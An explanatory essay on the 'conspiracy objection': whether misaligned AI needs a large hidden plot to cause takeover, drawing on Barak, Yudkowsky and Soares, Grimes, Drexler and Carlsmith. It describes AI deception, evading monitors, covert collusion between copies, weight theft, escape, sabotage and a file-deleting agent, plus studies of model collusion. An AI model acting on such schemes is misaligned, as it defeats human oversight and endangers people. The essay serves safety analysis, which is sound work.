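# Would a misaligned AI need a large secret plot to cause serious harm?

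## The objection and what it assumes

An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour serves aims that its developers did not intend. Some researchers have warned for two decades that misaligned AI could permanently take control of the world away from people. One reply, the conspiracy objection, is that such a takeover is unlikely because a deceptive AI would have to coordinate and hide a large plot across many copies of itself and several generations of models, without making a single mistake that anybody caught.

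The best-known recent version of the objection comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. Barak replied that month with a post, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, and made the objection in the discussion under it.

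Yudkowsky and Soares compared testing an AI to giving a dictator a trial run. Someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country might first have him pretend to be the dictator of a town, but Bob's good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with a real army. Barak answered that AI would involve a long series of Bobs. The present ones do short coding jobs. Later ones would do the work of an intern, then of a senior employee, then manage teams of other Bobs, and perhaps govern a town and a province before anyone gave them a country. To hide their aims, all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful at every stage, even though these systems still fail at other tasks.

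Barak also doubts that a misaligned AI would wait to act. He pictures a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. For the plot to stay hidden, one of them would have to acquire a secret aim, care about nothing short of taking over the world, regard later models as its own side, and so "lie in wait" for a generation strong enough to act. He finds this combination implausible. A model with more ordinary secret aims would have reason to act on them early. If it already ran a fair-sized company, for instance, it could use the company to pursue them. And with many copies of models from several companies in use, some might get caught even if every copy calculated its chances correctly.

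### The Sable scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their case with a story about Sable, an AI model built by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic tests Sable on hard mathematical problems, running it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. During the night, its reasoning changes until Galvanic's monitoring tools can no longer recognise it, and the alarms that should go off when it considers escape don't. Galvanic will train Sable the next day on the thinking that led to its answers, so Sable repeats certain thoughts while it solves the problems, and the training plants them in every later copy. Sable also holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it would have drawn too much attention.

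Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies on their networks find the planted thoughts, begin to work together, and steal the file that holds Sable's weights, the numbers that make it up. One copy runs unwatched on 2,000 GPUs and directs the rest. For months they collect money and influence through scams, freelance work and friendships with isolated people, and later they sabotage rival AI projects. Six months after an engineered virus breaks out, a tenth of humanity is dead. Robots begin to replace the workers, and Sable eventually redesigns itself into a superintelligence that has no use for the survivors.

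The authors offer the details as illustration and only the ending as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. They could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself, and the story would have gone almost straight from the overnight test to superintelligence. This matters for the conspiracy objection because the faster story has hardly any of the long, flawless hiding that Barak finds hard to believe.

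The faster story instead assumes a sudden jump in ability, which critics attack separately. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Clara Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend this assumption, although she thinks their conclusion depends on it. Yudkowsky told her that it does not.

Sable is also an unusual conspirator. The book compares it to 200,000 brains that share memories, so on the decisive night there is one plotter and no accomplice who could talk. Later copies don't need to be recruited, because training has already given them the plan. 80,000 Hours' video about the book, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, changes this. As AI in Context explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and their retelling, the video's Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in text, as current models do. This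 makes the story more realistic, but it also strengthens the objection, because there are now many plotters and each leaves a chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers) that somebody might read.

### What the words mean

A model is the trained system, and a company can run many copies of it at once. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A thousand agents may all run on copies of one model, so it is unclear whether they count as a thousand plotters or one.

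Scheming means covertly pursuing unintended aims while pretending to be aligned. Much misalignment involves no scheming. A coding agent that deletes its user's files because an empty folder makes the task easier is misaligned, and it may do so in plain view. The conspiracy objection is about scheming, so evidence that models seldom scheme doesn't rule out this kind of harm.

Takeover means AI systems gaining control that humans cannot reverse. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and irreversibility separates takeover from other disasters. Barak doubts that takeover will be a single event, because AI systems are likely to acquire the relevant abilities, such as those in hacking or biology, at different stages.

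A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. OpenAI used the phrase for a July 2026 incident in which its own agents worked together through unapproved channels. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enough of a warning shot to justify waiting for one, according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025).

### Five premises

Barak did not set the argument out in steps, and he would reject some of the steps below. But a person who concludes from the difficulty of conspiracy that misaligned AI is unlikely to do serious harm needs all of these:

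1. Serious harm from misaligned AI requires takeover.
2. Takeover requires many AI systems to act together.
3. Those systems must hide their aims until they can win.
4. Imperfect systems will slip while they hide.
5. People will notice a slip and act on it in time.

Premises 1 to 3 rule out every way to reach disaster except a large hidden plot, and premises 4 and 5 are supposed to show that such a plot fails. The argument does not hold if an AI could cause serious harm without a plot, or if a plot could succeed despite mistakes.

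Barak himself does not think that serious harm requires takeover. He wrote that AI systems can do a lot of bad things before any takeover, and that he expects them to if alignment fails. The relevant evidence concerns side effects (damage that an AI does while pursuing a task, without aiming to), plain errors, and trouble that arises among many systems with no common purpose. The best defence of the premise that serious harm requires takeover is that such harm may stay small enough to recover from, so the premise depends largely on what counts as "serious".

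Whether takeover needs many systems to act together depends partly on how much a single system can reach and partly on what "together" means. AI systems coordinate when they communicate or reason their way to a common plan and act on it. Their actions are correlated when they act alike because of a shared cause, such as common training or a common event, without a common plan. The essay *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* describes how copies could turn on people at the same time without having plotted to. One copy might think for longer in use than it ever did in testing, conclude that obedience does not serve its values, and pass that conclusion on to other copies. Or a news event that most copies learn about might prompt them all to turn. These are thought experiments, and no such case has been observed, but they show a gap in the objection because there would be no secret to discover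 before the copies turned.

The longer the time between a model acquiring an unintended aim and being able to win, the longer a plot must stay hidden, which strengthens the objection. The objection is also stronger if some model might act early, despite poor odds, because it expected stronger models to follow. Such an attempt would probably fail, and people would see it.

The most intuitive premise is that imperfect systems slip up. The record of large human secrets is some evidence for it, though copies of one model may not leak as separate people do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that a system has to prove itself in less critical decisions long before an organisation trusts it with consequential ones, and that it will fail there if it takes orders too literally or lacks common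 sense.

That filter works well against systems that blunder but much less well against deceptive alignment, where a system appears aligned during testing or early use, and so passes the filter, then turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on detection for this case. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to look for deceit. Whether these methods will be good enough is an empirical question, and the answer may change from one generation of models to the next.

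The last premise assumes both that people will notice a slip and that they will act on it in time, but the first can easily happen without the second. A company can see a failure, fix the visible part of it and release the model anyway. People also disagree about how far lessons from the failures of weak systems apply to strong ones, and later AI systems may learn from a failed attempt too.

### A strong and a moderate version

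In its strong version, the objection is that a plot of this kind cannot succeed, so people need not worry about misaligned AI. That conclusion requires all five premises, and each must be close to certain. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 59 per cent sure that all five are true (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The remaining 41 per cent is the probability that at least one premise is false, not the probability of takeover. Sceptics can apply the same arithmetic to the case for AI danger, and Alexander considers it reasonable to reply that this case depends on a chain of many assumptions, any of which could fail.

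Barak makes the more moderate claim that if AI is heading for catastrophe, people will see failures first, and those failures will grow. He expects the harm to rise roughly exponentially, as other measures of AI have. His claim assumes that misaligned systems will slip and that people will notice, but not that anyone will respond well. He says people might "explain away" the failures and still end up in a very bad place, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". He also concedes that once AI models are deeply integrated into infrastructure, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction, if all of them suddenly acted maliciously at once, but he doubts this could happen without earlier signs.

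The moderate version is much harder to dismiss, but it does not follow from gradual progress alone. Collier infers that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people will get more than one shot. She adds that even the proponents of *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, expect plenty of chances to catch AI systems in the act. In the discussion under Barak's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's lead author, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous. But he thought it would be so fast that he did not expect to see a scheming AI take over its developer's datacentre, get caught and get shut down before another one succeeded. On his view, there may well be small failures without the large, instructive ones. The disagreement is about how fast AI progresses relative to how fast people can learn from that progress.

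Barak returned to the subject in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), four months before the incident that OpenAI called a warning shot. He wrote that researchers did not see very significant scheming or collusion in models, so developers could use models to monitor other models. He called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far. But he warned that models already understood their own situation well enough that, if they did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. His evidence is therefore least dependable in the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. He was more pessimistic about the response, writing that alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes, that society showed no signs of getting ready, and that he was not confident governments would use even a pause in AI development wisely.

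## Why large secrets leak, and how far that applies to copies of an AI

Most people who find the conspiracy objection persuasive are thinking of human plots, and they expect that if thousands of people share a secret, one of them will talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to quantify that intuition in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would need more silent accomplices than anyone could find.

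### A formula for leaks

Grimes assumes that everyone in a plot tries to keep it secret, that each person has the same small chance p of letting it out in a given year, and that a single leak ends it. With N people, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of a random process in which leaks arrive independently. The probability L that the plot has failed after t years is then

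L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

A secret is more likely to leak as more people keep it or more time passes, but how fast the risk grows depends on the chance that any one person exposes it in a given year. Grimes estimated that chance from three secrets that came out. PRISM, the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, ran for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from infected African-American men for 25 years. The FBI's forensic laboratory kept using unsound methods for six years after its managers learned of the problem.

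For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time of exposure, and solved for p. If all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency count as conspirators, p is about 4 in a million per year. It is almost the same for the Public Health Service, with 6,700 officers. For the FBI laboratory, with 500 staff, it is 245 in a million, about 60 times higher.

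Grimes used the lowest value, which favours the plotters. Even so, a moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95 per cent chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. To keep the risk of exposure under 5 per cent, a plot lasting five years could have about 2,500 members, and one lasting fifty years only 251. The formula probably underestimates the risk of exposure for very large plots, since the yearly rate cannot rise above one leak. It gives a conspiracy of ten million people a 37 per cent chance of staying secret through its first year.

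Within a week of publication, contributors to PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) were discussing a "basic mathematical flaw" in the paper. For a one-off plot whose members gradually die, Grimes's curves showed the chance that the secret had leaked rising and then falling, which is impossible because a leaked secret cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula for groups that change in size with one that adds up the leak rate over time, so the curves only rise. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

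The data are a bigger problem than the algebra. Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that failed, and nobody can count the ones that people are still keeping. Grimes had conceded that this might inflate p, but thought his cautious choices elsewhere more than made up for it. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew, which biases the model in both directions. Counting everyone at the National Security Agency makes each employee look too discreet, while counting everyone at NASA makes the moon hoax look harder to hide. Hagen suggests that a few hundred people might have been enough for the hoax. For 300 people over fifty years, the formula gives a 6 per cent chance of exposure with Grimes's lowest value of p and 97 per cent with his highest. With a range this wide, the model can't give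 a dependable number for any particular plot, though it supports the general idea that secrets with more keepers come out sooner.

Hagen also discusses a criticism from the philosopher M R. X. Dentith that matters more for AI, which is that the people who exposed these three secrets had not taken part in them. Snowden, the FBI's Frederic Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun of the Public Health Service worked inside the institutions, discovered what was going on and objected. A plot among copies of one model might have no such people around it. If training gave the model a hidden aim, every copy would have it, and none would have moral objections that the others lacked.

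On the other hand, AI systems have much less privacy than human plotters. A developer can record every word a copy writes, including its chain of thought, and can test thousands of copies separately in staged situations. The chance of a leak per copy could therefore be far lower or far higher than the chance per person, and we can't determine which from three government scandals.

### Counting slips

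For AI systems, it makes more sense to count the occasions on which a copy's hidden aim could show than to count person-years, because a copy may run for only a few minutes. If each of n occasions carries an independent chance q of a slip, the chance of no slip is (1 − q)^n. With q at 0.1 per cent, a model has a 37 per cent chance of no slip in 1,000 occasions, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance in 10,000. For a 90 per cent chance of no slip in 10,000 occasions, q would have to be no more than about 1 in 95,000.

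This is the strongest form of the conspiracy objection, but the calculation assumes that slips are independent, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations. Suppose that the 10,000 occasions fall into 50 kinds of 200 each, and that copies facing the same kind of situation either all slip or all keep the secret. Then n is effectively 50, and the chance of no slip rises from 0.005 per cent to 95 per cent. The average number of slips is ten in both cases, but independent copies slip at scattered times, while correlated copies usually don't slip at all and occasionally slip 200 times at once. Correlation therefore makes the secret more likely to hold, but it also means that one shared flaw can expose every copy.

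Uncertainty about what kind of model training has produced has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a scheming model never slips, and a 50 per cent chance that it slips on 0.2 per cent of occasions. The average rate is again 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a clean record over 10,000 occasions is now 50 per cent. So a long clean record is good evidence against a scheming model that sometimes slips, but almost no evidence against one that never does.

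How alike copies are can be partly measured. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming any city. When they rewarded pairs for giving the same answer, two copies of a model agreed 72 per cent of the time and two people 31 per cent. When they rewarded pairs for giving different answers, copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for people. Copies are much more correlated than people, but they don't always act alike. Naming a city is very different from keeping a secret, so we can't use these figures to set the value of n for a plot, but they suggest it would be smaller than the number of copies.

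### From a slip to a response

Grimes's model ends a plot at the first leak, but in his own examples the first warnings did not end it. As Hagen recounts, Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that his employer was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who worked for the agency, also raised the alarm. Little came of this until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Another group, which included an employee of the Public Health Service, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. According to Grimes, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI.

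For a slip to stop a misaligned AI, somebody must notice it, understand what it means and act on it in time. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the AI slips at least once, an 80 per cent chance that people then notice, a 50 per cent chance that they recognise a hidden aim rather than a bug, and a 50 per cent chance that they then do something effective. The chance that a slip stops the AI is then about 20 per cent (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). These values are illustrative, but a plot that is almost certain to produce a slip can still have about an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

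Repeated slips raise the figure. If each slip has a fresh 20 per cent chance of leading to an effective response, ten slips give an 89 per cent chance that at least one does (1 − 0.8^10). This is a good reason to take comfort from Barak's prediction that failures will come early and grow. However, responses can be correlated, just as slips can. Suppose the 50 per cent chance of action means that half of companies would act on the evidence and half never would. Ten slips then raise the chance of an effective response to only about 50 per cent, and a hundred would raise it no further. A company that explained away the first incident because it wanted to release a product may have the same motive to explain away the tenth.

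The hardest of these steps is also different for AI systems than for human plotters. Hagen thinks that Snowden succeeded where others had failed because he had proof. Developers can get proof of what an AI did by keeping a log, but they may not be able to tell from it why the AI did it. A human whistle-blower explains what the secret is, whereas a model that does something strange may give no explanation or a false one, and the most likely cause is often a simple error. People may therefore find an AI's slip easier to notice than a human conspirator's, but harder to understand.

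The plotters also need less secrecy than Grimes's model implies. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies succeed with temporary and imperfect secrecy. Exposure comes too late if the plotters have already achieved their purpose, and after a takeover there would be no remedy.

### Whether AI systems need to talk to each other

Messages between plotters are evidence that people can find. The OpenAI agents that coordinated in 2026, for instance, left messages that people later read. An AI plot that needed no messages would be much harder to detect, but researchers disagree about whether such a plot is possible.

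Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems they don't trust. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, proposes dividing large tasks among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, and specialised agents would carry it out in small steps while other systems monitored them. To deceive people, the proposers and the critics would have to collude. Drexler lists six conditions that make this easier or harder:

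| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many |
| If one refuses | The plot survives | The plot fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Diverse, often opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

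Drexler says developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right, because diverse and competing critics catch more mistakes. He argues that people can build such systems, but doesn't claim that every arrangement of AIs will be safe. Thousands of copies of one model with access to the open internet would meet several of the conditions on the left. Drexler accepts that copies might back up each other's deceptions and that a designer must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information.

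Critics reply that sufficiently capable systems could collude even under the conditions on the right. For example, people might set two AIs to watch each other. Both AIs would gain by betraying people together, but if only one tried, the other could report it. If each knows that the other reasons exactly as it does, it also knows that they will make the same choice, so neither can end up betraying people alone. Both prefer joint betrayal to joint loyalty, so they betray people without ever having communicated. People can't enter a similar arrangement with the AIs because they can't follow the AIs' reasoning well enough to predict it. On this view, AI systems will also become more alike as they improve, because there are fewer ways to reason well than to reason badly.

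The argument is much stronger for two systems than for a hundred. Suppose an AI thinks that each other system has a 95 per cent chance of independently reaching the same conclusion, and that a single refusal would ruin the plot. If it needs ten others, the chance that all of them join is 60 per cent. If it needs a hundred, the chance is 0.6 per cent. The odds are much better if the plot can survive refusals or if the systems' conclusions are strongly correlated. Even then, the systems would have to choose the same moment and method, and a shared wish to betray people might not be enough for them to do that.

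Some current models reason in roughly the way this argument requires. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Without information about the other player, eight of the nine almost always defected. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and had fully switched by between 60 and 80 per cent. Their written reasoning suggests they cooperated mostly out of self-interest, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice.

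The other three models didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all at 100, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, as the arithmetic above suggests. None of the games involved betraying people, so the results are evidence about whether models can use this kind of reasoning, not about whether they would use it for a plot.

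It is less clear that better reasoning would help AI systems coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models often matched or beat people at making the same choice without communicating, but did badly where the obvious choice depended on culture or a feel for numbers. Giving models more time to reason did not help, and sometimes made them worse. However, Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. More capable models may therefore be more willing to rely on their copies without being any better at guessing where or when to coordinate with them.

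### Rivals and relatives

The pseudonymous blogger titotal argues that mistrust would break up alliances among AI systems with different goals. Many stories of AI takeover assume that each AI cares only about its own goal. If so, an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips and one whose goal is to fill it with pencils can't both succeed. Even two versions of one system may be enemies if an update changed the goal slightly. Such AIs might work together against people for a while, but each would know that the other meant to destroy it afterwards.

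titotal puts illustrative numbers on this. If two AIs both wait and build up their strength, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning in the end. If one attacks the other first, the attacker's chance is 51 per cent and the victim's 10. If both attack, each has 20. Attacking is better whatever the other does, since 51 beats 50 and 20 beats 10, so the alliance collapses although both would have been better off keeping it. An AI might also inform on a rival to earn people's trust.

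This result depends on a single percentage point. If attacking first gave a 49 per cent chance instead of 51, two AIs that trusted each other to wait would have no reason to attack. AIs willing to accept a share of the universe could also strike a bargain, which titotal's all-or-nothing AIs cannot. Still, the example shows that a common enemy isn't enough to hold an alliance together, so the sceptic is right to ask what else would.

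The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger answers that the AIs may not be rivals. He expects the advanced systems of a given time to be similar in how aligned they are. Many will be copies of one model. Others will be further-trained versions of that model, which he thinks will mostly keep its goals, or will come from the same training process, which will tend to produce similar goals. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could also pass on its goals. If he is right, either nearly all of these systems will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. Misaligned ones would have little reason to inform on each other or to fear replacement by the next version, so they could wait for the best moment and act against people together.

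Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagrees with several steps. He thinks that alignment depends heavily on the data developers use to adapt a model to its task, which will vary even if the underlying algorithms don't. He adds that people are built very much alike and still fail to coordinate, and that even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. He also denies that similarity would prevent early warnings, because a group of similar AIs that is bad at deception will still give itself away unless its abilities jump suddenly from harmless to overwhelming. He thinks similarity mainly removes the chance that an AI with other aims will expose the plot. Hubinger replied that people should catch AIs that are bad at deception during training and would then not release them. The two disagree mainly about whether AI systems become good at hiding before or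 after they become dangerous, and less about whether copies would cooperate.

An experiment by Tan, Olhava and colleagues, published in November 2026 as *More than Independent*, supports parts of both positions. The researchers gave copies of a model a quiz in which each copy held only some of the answers, and the rules forbade sharing. The copies could write on a public wiki but could find a page only by guessing its exact title. They were not told that the other players were copies. On average across five models, copies obtained and used a missing answer in 17 per cent of cases when there were two of them and in 56 per cent when there were 128. In the largest groups, the rate ranged from 13 to 93 per cent, depending on the model.

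The rise in success with more copies fits the second row of Drexler's table, though it seems to contradict the first. A copy needed only one other copy to have posted the answer under the title it guessed, so each extra copy added another chance of success, and copies that refused didn't stop the others. Tan and colleagues point to other work in which larger groups coordinated worse because every member had to pick the same target at once. More copies therefore make a plot easier if any few of them can carry it out, but harder if it needs all of them.

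With up to 16 copies, the researchers could predict the result from how pairs behaved, assuming that copies acted independently. With 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. Copies of one of them posted more often after reading a page where many others had already posted. So copies that at first only act alike can start to influence each other and coordinate.

As Drexler would expect, every group that mixed models colluded less than the average for single-model groups of its models, weighted by each model's share of the group. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the same page title 64 per cent of the time and two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so 30 per cent of the time, but one copy of each matched only 5 per cent of the time. Across 14 models, capability made no clear difference to how much they colluded.

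Sharing quiz answers is a small offence, and the larger groups included only modest-sized open models. The copies found each other without messages, but they left their answers on pages that anyone could read, so the result was not secret. The finding that should worry developers most is that copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule against sharing was in force, but when the researchers removed it, the copies settled on one page title and obtained the missing answers in 55 per cent of cases. They had been able to find each other all along, and a test that included the rule would not have revealed this.

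## Whether takeover needs many AI systems to agree

Collusion matters less if one AI could take over alone, or if several could take control from people without working together. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separates these possibilities. He starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI, or a set of AIs, would succeed at takeover if it tried. He describes four kinds. The last column, on secrecy, follows from his definitions, though he does not sort the kinds that way himself.

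| Advantage | What must be true | What could prevent it | Shared secret needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one agent | No, though the agent may have to hide its own aims |
| Coordination | A set of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | Relying less on AI agents to restrain each other, and blocking communication between them | Usually |
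| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a set of agents all sought power within a short period, without coordinating | Training systems differently, so that they don't all fail together | No |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | Containing each attempt before the next one | No |

Only the coordination case is a conspiracy. An AI with a unilateral advantage has no accomplices who could expose it. It may still have had to hide its aims while it grew stronger, so the argument about slips applies to it too, but if its abilities jumped suddenly, it might not have had to hide for long.

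In the correlation cases, the AIs have no common plan for people to discover. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping from an AI company and copying itself across server farms in one country. Later, another agent does the same in a different country, perhaps without knowing about the first escape. The two might even fight each other. If such escapes happen often enough and people can't contain them, humans still lose control, and every step could happen openly.

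Carlsmith treats all four as positions an AI could be in without acting on them. Once an AI could take over, safety depends on its choosing not to. He also notes that an advantage is a matter of degree. Successive models may each have a better chance of taking over than the last, with no particular day on which an AI acquires the advantage.

Whether a takeover is a conspiracy depends on what counts as one AI. In 2024, Carlsmith counted copies as a single agent if they came from the same lineage and worked towards the same outcome. Ten thousand copies of a model that share its goals would then be one agent, along with any later versions that keep those goals. Copies that each wanted power for themselves would be separate agents, like clones of a selfish person. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith had come to think it might be simpler to count every running copy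 as a separate AI. Sable's copies, which found each other on customers' networks and stole the model's weights, are one agent under the 2024 definition and a conspiracy under the 2025 one.

The choice of definition doesn't change the risk. Under any definition, copies leave evidence if they have to exchange messages to coordinate, which a single copy doesn't need to do. So fewer cases avoid the conspiracy objection than Carlsmith's older definition suggests. The AI would have to be able to take over from one place, or spread so fast that nobody has time to read the messages between its copies.

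### Using AIs to guard against AIs

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, and that they may well succeed. By the time the first superintelligent AI arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already have improved cybersecurity and tested the systems that monitor it, and competing companies would probably have AIs close behind. It is also unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over a very large number of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than people. Still, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone if AI capabilities rose extremely fast.

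This defence against a lone AI has a cost, because much of it consists of other AIs. Carlsmith's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. At some point, people will build an AI agent so powerful that only other powerful AI agents can stop it from taking over.
2. People will therefore rely on those other agents, for example to defend networks against a superhuman hacker or to supervise an assistant whose work no person can follow.
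3. The guards and the agent they guard against will then have more power between them than everybody else.
4. If they can coordinate, they could take over together.

If people prevent any single AI from becoming able to take over alone, they may create a situation in which several AIs could take over by coordinating. This partly supports the conspiracy objection, since a takeover would need several AIs to agree, but people would then be relying on those AIs not to agree.

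The argument can fail at the first step, because things other than AI agents may also be able to stop an AI agent. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own could do some of this work. Looking for a security hole in code, or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, doesn't require a system to plan months ahead. People could also use ordinary software whose properties they can verify, and they would still have their existing institutions and infrastructure.

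Some kinds of defence may also be easier than attack, in which case a weaker system could hold off a stronger one. People disagree about how far this applies to the things that most need protecting. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes one RAND paper's optimistic view that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. If those safeguards worked, they would also protect against people who used an obedient superintelligence to attack, so the benefit would be large. But a defender has to protect everything that matters, including old equipment that nobody has updated for years, while an attacker can choose where to strike.

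The argument can also fail at the last step, because agents that restrain each other may have no way to coordinate. People might deny them any unmonitored channel. Carlsmith thinks this could be an important defence against AIs that are somewhat better than people, but hard to maintain against much more capable AIs working in settings that people don't understand. Overall, he thinks that if AI development continues unabated, some set of agents will probably have a coordination advantage eventually.

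Blocking communication between AI systems does not help if the AI guards are misaligned for the same reason as the system they watch. Suppose any one of three guards could stop a rogue AI, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unwilling to. If those chances are independent, all three fail 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1^3). If common training gave the guards the same flaw, so that either all of them are willing or none is, all three fail 10 per cent of the time, even if they never communicate. Using guards from different companies would bring the figure closer to 0.1 per cent if the companies train their models differently enough.

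### How one attempt can set off others

Without coordination, many AIs are very unlikely to seek power at exactly the same moment. Carlsmith accepts this, but points out that a common event could bring their attempts close together. A war or a natural disaster might make a power grab more likely to succeed for many AIs at once. One AI's visible attempt could do the same by causing disorder that others could exploit. Other AIs might also join the attempt because they expected it to succeed and wanted a share of the power.

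An attempt that was about to fail could also lead other AIs to rebel, because people might respond by retraining or shutting down similar systems. Suppose an AI values success at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and continued obedience at 50. It should rebel only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent, so if it thinks the chance is 20 per cent, it obeys. Then another AI is caught, and the first expects developers to retrain it so thoroughly that it now values obedience at only 10. The threshold for rebelling falls to 10 per cent, so the AI rebels even though its aims and its chance of success haven't changed.

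In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith stresses two factors that this example leaves out. An AI may object to what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing, and it may have limited use for the power it would gain. An AI with strong inhibitions of this kind would not rebel at 20 per cent, or perhaps at all. Also, an AI can only respond to an attempt it knows about, so developers have a reason to be careful about what their systems learn during an incident.

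Before a crisis, an AI like the one in the example has only a disposition to rebel under conditions that haven't occurred yet, so there is no plot to find. Developers would have to stage those conditions convincingly to see the disposition. In the quiz experiment, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded only after the researchers removed the rule against it, which is a harmless example of how much a change of conditions can matter.

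If attempts are spread out over a longer period, the outcome depends mostly on how quickly people respond. Suppose AI systems break loose six times a year on average, independently of each other, and people would lose control if three were loose at once. The number loose at any time then follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is the yearly rate multiplied by the time people need to contain each one. If they need two weeks, the mean is 0.23 and three or more systems are loose about 0.2 per cent of the time. If they need six months and the AIs behave the same way, the mean is 3 and three or more are loose 58 per cent of the time.

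This supports the sceptic's view as long as people contain escapes quickly and the escapes are independent. If a crisis prompts three systems to escape in the same week, a response that takes two weeks won't contain the first before the others escape. Carlsmith thinks long-term correlation is easier to guard against than short-term correlation, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt. He also thinks short-term correlation is harder to guard against than coordination, because cutting off communication between AIs can stop them from coordinating but not from seeking power separately at about the same time.

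### A single rogue system

If one rogue system is enough, running more copies increases the risk. The conspiracy objection assumes the reverse, because more plotters mean more chances of a leak. Suppose a million copies are running and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. A failure rate that would look excellent in a test can therefore still make at least one rogue copy likely. Most such copies would probably go rogue at a bad moment and with few resources, so the important question is what one could do before people stopped it.

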